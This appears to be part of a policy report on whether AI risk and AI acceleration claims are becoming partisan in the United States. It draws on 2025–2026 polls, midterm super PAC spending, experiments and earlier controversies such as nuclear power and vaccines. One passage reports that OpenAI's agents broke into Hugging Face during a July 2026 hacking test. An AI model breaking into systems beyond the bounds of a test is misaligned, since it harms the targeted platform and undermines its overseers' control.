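Voters' answers have depended on both the date and the question. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Tech Brew gives its results by party. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults about risk. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the government and in companies over two years. The newest figures come from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The figures in the table are percentages.

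| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI | About 15 points lower | About 15 points higher | Tech Brew |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51 | 50 | Tech Brew |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | Eom and colleagues |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54 | 70 | Pew Research Center |
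| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 74 | 61 | Pew Research Center |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59 | 60 | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 65 | 53 | Pew Research Center |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | Labow |

Pew asked the same question in 2023 and 2025, so wording cannot explain the change between those years. Republicans were the more worried party under Biden, and the parties were level a few months into Trump's second term. The party out of the White House often worries more, as it did about the budget deficit in polls from 2007 and 2011. This pattern would also account for the reversal in confidence in the government, since that question is in effect about whose officials will do the regulating.

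It explains the answers about companies less well, since the same companies were building AI under both presidents. Democrats and Republicans distrusted them equally in 2024, and two years later Democrats distrusted them more by 12 points. Republicans may have warmed to the companies because Trump embraced them. A Harris poll that Axios reported in 2026 is consistent with this. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's scores differed by only one point. It had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

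The wording of the question explains part of the 22-point gap in September 2026. Older questions asked how people feel about AI or how risky it is. This one asked whether the pace is "too fast", which is closer to asking whether to slow down, and the president had rejected a slowdown less than two weeks before the interviews began. Some Democrats may have answered to criticise Trump, and some Republicans to defend him. The table has no earlier figures for this question, so it cannot show how much of the gap is new.

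In the AP-NORC poll, the same people, interviewed in the same week, divided by party on some questions about AI but not others. They divided on how fast AI is moving, but similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities for the government. About 8 in 10 adults gave human control that priority, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China and growing the economy, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

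Mentioning China has a similar effect in other polls. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported in September on a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The public mostly agrees about the danger but divides over slowing down when the question mentions the risk of falling behind, which Trump has stressed in his own arguments.

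Neither party yet owns AI risk as a political issue. Democrats are clearly more worried about the pace of AI, which meets half of the definition. But only 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither, even though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. Trust is an imperfect guide to which party people associate with warnings about AI, but none of the questions in the table measured that directly. Nor did they measure whether people believe that AI is speeding up its own development, so how that belief relates to party among voters is unmeasured.

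### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future began with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First started a few months later and supports stronger safeguards, with Anthropic's backing. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

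Each super PAC network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the networks did not divide along party lines. Brockman funded the opponents of regulation in the same year that his company asked for mandatory reporting on self-improvement.

The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First took place within one party. In June they spent more than $21 million on the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Public First backed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for AI safety. Leading the Future's money probably hurt Bores, but it did not give Lasher a reason to defend the industry.

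After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

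Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, but their losses are weak evidence about the politics of AI. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans were losing close races regardless of who paid for their advertisements. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count doesn't separate AI money from the larger sums that cryptocurrency companies spent.

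The campaigns divided somewhat by party on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. But voters also rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, a margin so wide that many Republicans must have voted the same way. A homeowner can vote against a data centre because of the electricity bill or the noise and have no opinion on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

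## Could early movers fix the politics of AI acceleration claims?

In September 2026 President Trump rejected the AI companies' call for a slowdown before any equally prominent Democrat had endorsed it. If the older controversies are a guide, so early a cue might settle for decades which party's voters believe that AI is speeding up its own development and which party's voters dismiss the idea. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

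1. Most voters have weak views on the question.
2. Voters can see where their own leaders stand.
3. Leaders of a rival party take the opposite position.
4. Once voters have divided, they stay divided in the same way.

All four held in Sweden for several years after the Centre Party turned against reactors. The table compares Sweden with the other cases. "Remedy" means what the worried side wanted: fewer reactors, labels or bans for GM crops, no compulsory vaccination, or slower AI development.

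| Case | Opinion beforehand | First mover | Rival's response | Who pays for the remedy | How long the alignment lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Mildly favourable in 1964 | Democratic leaders for reactors in the 1950s; scientists and activists against them from about 1970 | Republicans kept asking for more reactors | Utilities and their customers | Leaders: mid-1970s to about 2020. Voters: still divided |
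| Swedish nuclear power | 43 percent had no settled view in 1973 | Centre Party, 1973 | Social Democrats and Conservatives backed reactors by 1975 | Power companies, industry and electricity customers | Centre voters stayed hostile for decades, but a left-right division slowly replaced the original one |
| GM crops in the United States | Few firm opinions | Activists, from 1992 | None, since leaders of both parties supported the crops | Seed companies and large growers | Never formed among voters |
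| HPV vaccine | Unfamiliar when regulators approved it in 2006 | Merck and Governor Perry, for compulsory vaccination | Other conservatives opposed them | Merck, and girls who went unvaccinated | Still visible in state legislators' votes up to 2020 |
| Covid vaccines | Parties less than 2 points apart on vaccines in earlier outbreaks | Trump, playing down the disease in March 2020 | Democrats urged caution and later required vaccination | People exposed to infection | From 2020 to at least 2025 |
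| AI acceleration | Unmeasured on the factual claim; worry about AI common in both parties | Researchers and company heads, from 2023; Trump against a slowdown in 2026 | No equally prominent Democrat has taken the other side | AI companies, chipmakers and investors | Too early to say |

The first prominent politician's position predicted the eventual sides in only two of the five older cases, Sweden and Covid. In the other three, American Democrats promoted reactors before they opposed them, conservatives refused to follow Perry, and no national leader took up the campaign against GM crops.

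Of the three cases, GM crops are also the closest to AI in who would pay for the remedy. Growers and seed companies had allies in both parties, so the leaders of both avoided a fight. AI companies and their investors also have allies in both parties, and they paid for advertisements supporting Democrats and Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

Most people know little about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in three countries whether programs such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following a fixed set of rules, or through a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. 24 percent correctly chose prediction, fewer than would have by guessing at random. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 29 percent of Americans were not sure whether to be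 optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other in a year.

People's feelings about AI are stronger than their knowledge of it. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that had opposed federal limits on state AI laws. Thirty-six percent called AI a big threat, 35 percent called it concerning, and 8 percent called it exciting. A politician who tells voters that AI is wonderful is therefore talking to many people who already disagree. Few voters have had reason to consider the narrower question of whether AI is speeding up AI research, so leaders have more room to influence their answers.

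Trump stated his position forcefully, but many of his supporters had not taken it up. On 14 September he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken over the next two days, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, with 42 percent unsure. Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80 percent of Democrats, and 28 percent of Republicans believed that safety was Trump's priority too. His message had also varied. Just before the hoax posts, he was saying only that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*).

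The parties were further apart on other questions that month. In a YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Views on strict regulation did not differ significantly by party (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Cobb County Courier). The gap between the parties has probably grown, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest, because the questions differ.

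The weakest premise is the one about a rival. In September 2026, Wilkins argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to exploit voters' mistrust of AI companies. Some leaders were still changing their minds. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promoted data centres in February 2026 and signed an order restricting them a few months later. According to Cupp's *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, welcomed a $40 billion investment by Google and then paused approvals for about 1,800 data centre projects. Members of Congress are more clearly divided. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a Republican consensus for light regulation and a gap between the parties that Trump has widened, though none of the Republicans the reporter talked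 to wanted to leave AI entirely unregulated.

But Trump may not need a Democratic rival. By blaming Democrats for the panic, he gave his supporters a reason to see the warnings as partisan, even though they came mostly from company executives and scientists.

Nobody can yet test whether a political alignment on AI would last. Earlier alignments lasted from a few years to half a century, and some voters changed sides when their leaders did. Swedish Conservatives and Liberals came to support reactors within months of hearing their leaders defend them. Trump has changed his message on vaccines several times, so his position on AI may change too.

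### Why the sides could set quickly

Voters cannot see for themselves whether AI research is speeding up, and even outside experts struggle to check the companies' figures. People who can't check a claim have to judge it by who makes it, and liberals and conservatives trust different people.

Focus groups in July 2026 showed this happening before Trump spoke. The research firm Engagious tested a script on AI risk with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Yet in the Harris poll reported by Axios in May, OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, so a Republican might like a company and still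 ignore its chief executive's warnings.

According to Basu, Trump's posts also put fear of AI in the same category as older partisan disputes over climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. A Trump supporter who already distrusts climate scientists can apply the same distrust to AI researchers without learning anything about AI.

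The parties also started close enough together on AI that either could have become the more worried one. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, and they might well have stayed so if Kamala Harris had won in 2024 and embraced the AI companies as Trump did. Which party worried more may therefore have depended on who was president, the kind of accident that the path-dependence theory predicts.

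State legislators of both parties cooperated on early AI bills, but such agreement can erode. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in 2021 and 2022 and studied laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, but the case studies also showed early cooperation between the parties. AI had no settled definition and no established groups of supporters and opponents, and legislators of both parties trusted academic experts. Sponsors could also use "subsystem shopping", which means choosing the policy area where a bill would meet the least resistance. For example, they could present a rule on algorithms as a matter of insurance rather than policing.

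Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, companies coordinated their lobbying, and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it. A slowdown would restrict AI far more than anything in those early laws, so it is likely to divide legislators more.

Voters' economic beliefs may add to the division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by whom they expected AI to help or harm, and found that these beliefs already correlated with political preferences. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt.

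### Why they may not set

Both parties are split between allies of the industry and people who distrust it. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that Trump's voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris's but still doubted that the industry should develop it without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "by and large" not persuaded that having no regulation was best. In the week that Trump blamed Democrats for the backlash, a poll found that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centres (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). Republican critics of AI include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who has proposed an AI bill of rights for citizens. On the Democratic side, Patheos' *AI as Political Issue* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed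 a bill that would have made AI companies liable for the harm they do.

Industry money could make voters less likely to follow the leaders of either party on AI. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had shaped its position. Opponents of AI can easily make this charge against politicians who receive money from technology investors, and Trump can make it against Democrats whose campaigns Anthropic's allies support.

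Many people also have direct experience with AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 67 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had used it in the past month. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses Gallup's panel of American workers, finds that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and with further controls for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more.

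Workers' fear of losing their jobs followed a different pattern. The parties were equally worried through 2025, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened that jobs and education did not explain. Experience of AI at work therefore does not stop people's beliefs about it from becoming partisan. Most people would also learn very little about acceleration from that experience. A programmer may notice that agents finish longer tasks than they did a year ago, but a nurse who uses AI to write notes has no way to tell whether AI is helping to build its successor.

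A dramatic incident could outweigh cues. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a second round of focus groups in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Conservatives who had dismissed the danger in July now found it plausible, and many participants were horrified. The groups were small, though, and Engagious made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction.

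A serious incident does not change opinion unless people learn about it, and most of the participants had not heard of the break-in before the session. Two months after the break-in, Trump still called the danger a hoax. Older accidents suggest that any effect might not last. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl raised opposition to reactors across party lines, but most of the increase faded within a year. A larger AI incident might worry both parties more without changing the gap between them.

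### What happens when a politician takes up AI

Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians can mobilise voters over AI. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults, 3,979 of them in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone else read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to promote the technology and protect workers.

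People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions that matched the statements. The table gives the control group's answers and the effect of each statement in percentage points.

| What people read | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
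|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 percent | 45 percent |
| Optimistic statement | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced statement | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic statement | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements changed people's policy preferences but did not make them more willing to act. They also weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement mainly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly made optimists more concerned about jobs. Of the roughly 3 percent of participants who signed a petition, 52 percent chose the balanced one. The results were similar in all three countries and did not depend on ideology. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

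Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation and polarisation, which would explain why politicians had mostly avoided the issue. Their conclusion about mobilisation is too broad, because the pessimistic statement did not reduce people's willingness to sign. Polarisation also increased in some groups, including people over 65 and workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI.

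More importantly, the politician had no party, so the experiment gave people neither a side to join nor an opponent to dislike, as real politicisation does. It also concerned jobs rather than self-improvement, and took place before Trump returned to office. Its most useful lesson may be that arguments about AI do not by themselves split people into opposing camps. If camps form, party labels will probably contribute more than the arguments.

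Toscano and Stone's survey came closer to testing those labels. They told each person that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They then asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Limiting state laws was Trump's policy, but Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who supported it, and Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against them. However, people predict their own votes badly, and Toscano and Stone did not tell them that Trump supported limiting state laws.

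Another experiment shows that linking AI to a party can quickly reduce people's trust in it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot. Some first read a warning that such systems were biased towards the opposing party, next to a photograph of Altman with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warning made the chatbot 28 percent less persuasive. If voters come to associate the AI companies with the opposing party, they may discount the companies' reports of faster progress in the same way. None of these experiments linked the acceleration claim itself to a party.

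### The codings that could emerge

Because belief in acceleration and fear of AI do not have to go together, the parties could divide in several ways.

| Coding | Democrats | Republicans | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm against hoax | Believe the acceleration claim and fear AI | Dismiss both as exaggeration | Climate change |
| Shared facts, opposite remedies | Believe the claim and want to slow down | Believe the claim and want to win the race | Childhood vaccines in 2014, when the parties agreed on safety but not compulsion |
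| Fear without belief | Fear AI but dismiss acceleration as industry hype | Believe the claim and welcome it | None of the cases above |
| Populists against industry | Divided | Divided | GM crops in Europe |

The leaders' statements in September 2026 are closest to the second coding, since Trump did not deny that AI was advancing quickly. But his use of the word "hoax" pushes his supporters towards the first, because a voter who concludes that the danger is invented may also conclude that the speed is.

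The third coding would be the easiest to miss. Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from companies that profit when investors believe it, and by 2026 Democrats trusted those companies less than Republicans did. Someone on the left could think AI is overrated software from rich men and still fear that employers will use it to cut jobs, police will use it for surveillance and data centres will raise electricity bills. Some people on the left already talk about AI this way. Polls on general worry would show Democrats as the more alarmed party, but would not show that many of them did not believe the acceleration claim behind the most serious warnings.

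Under that coding, warnings about AI that improves itself would have few natural supporters. People who believed in acceleration would welcome it, while people who feared AI would want laws on layoffs, chatbots for children and data centres, and would see little need to monitor automated research. The AP-NORC poll is evidence against this, because 76 percent of Democrats told Labow's team that AI was developing too fast, and people who thought it was barely advancing would be unlikely to say that. However, some may have meant that companies are putting it into schools and offices too fast.

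The fourth coding would need politicians such as Hawley and Bernie Sanders to work together more closely than they have so far, and voters to think about AI as workers rather than as partisans. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial with 600 to 800 participants to test something similar. Some participants reflect on their economic group and others on their cultural group before giving their opinions on AI.

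### Advice on keeping AI risk out of party politics

Many people who work to reduce the risks of AI want to keep the issue from becoming identified with one party. They recommend plain language about shared interests, joint appearances by spokespeople from both parties, and silence on unrelated causes. Some also want companies to report incidents, and want experts and ordinary citizens to discuss rules before Congress fights over them. Some evidence supports this approach. Early state laws on AI passed with votes from both parties partly because their sponsors avoided partisan areas of policy. In Kashner and Stalinski's experiment, Republicans gave more to a net neutrality campaign when they heard the arguments before learning their party's position.

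But campaigners cannot stop an opponent from tying their cause to a party. Climate campaigners also appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, and the parties divided anyway. Quiet procedure worked for the hepatitis B vaccine because health officials could add it to a list of school requirements, but nobody could slow down the world's richest companies so quietly. Campaigners who avoid controversy may also ask for too little, or keep their distance from unions and civil rights groups that would be useful allies.

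Others recommend giving conservatives their own reasons to worry. Conservatives in Engagious' groups were reluctant to accept any safeguards, but they accepted specific ones, such as a way to switch off AI systems in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. This advice suits 2026, when Republicans hold the presidency and most of their voters put safety first. But any Republican politician who follows it has to contradict Trump. The focus groups also heard the script without anyone attacking it.

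A third group would accept one party owning the issue, most likely the Democrats. They argue that trying to stay neutral has kept safety campaigners close to the companies and away from people on the left who already distrust corporate power. Parties also prioritize the issues they own when they legislate, as Egan found. The main objection is that Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029, and a later Republican government could repeal any that became law. The left might also be a poor champion for the issue if many of its voters regard acceleration as hype.

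The advice to avoid a political owner seems most useful for the factual claim that AI is speeding up AI research. Legislators of both parties could support a law requiring companies to publish how much of their research AI does, because people who want to win a race also need to know how fast it is going. A slowdown already looks more partisan, and staying neutral will not undo what Trump has said about it. Even published figures would need a source that both parties trust. Democrats lost faith in the CDC when Kennedy took charge of its vaccine advice, and a federal AI office could lose one party's trust in the same way.

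### What would show by the end of 2027 that a coding had set

Pollsters would first have to ask about the claim itself, for example whether AI systems now do much of the work of developing better AI. The question should not mention Trump, China or a slowdown, since each brings in a partisan dispute. In Macy and colleagues' survey, the average gap between the parties passed 20 points only when people could see which party was more likely to agree. If several polling firms found a larger gap over six months, that would suggest party cues were influencing answers, unless the gap appeared only when the question named a leader. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say that Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, the smallest gap among the survey's eight issues.

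Voters who follow the news closely should divide by party before anyone else. If attentive Republicans were much more dismissive of acceleration than inattentive ones, and attentive Democrats were more convinced than inattentive ones, cues would be spreading as Zaller's model predicts. Pollsters could also ask which party comes to mind when people hear warnings about AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI in September 2026, while the AP-NORC poll later that month put Democrats slightly ahead. Neither result shows which party people associate with the warnings.

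Votes in Congress would be another sign. In 2025, senators of both parties voted together to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. If a 2027 bill that only required companies to report their progress split Congress along party lines, that would suggest the parties had come to disagree about the facts as well as the remedy. It would suggest the same if Republican critics such as Hawley and DeSantis dropped the subject as candidates prepared for the 2028 presidential primaries.

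The most revealing test would be a leader changing his mind. If Trump endorsed safety rules after a serious incident and Republican voters followed him, their earlier opposition would have depended on him and could change again. If they refused, as some of his supporters did when he recommended the Covid vaccines, their opposition would no longer depend on the leader who started it.
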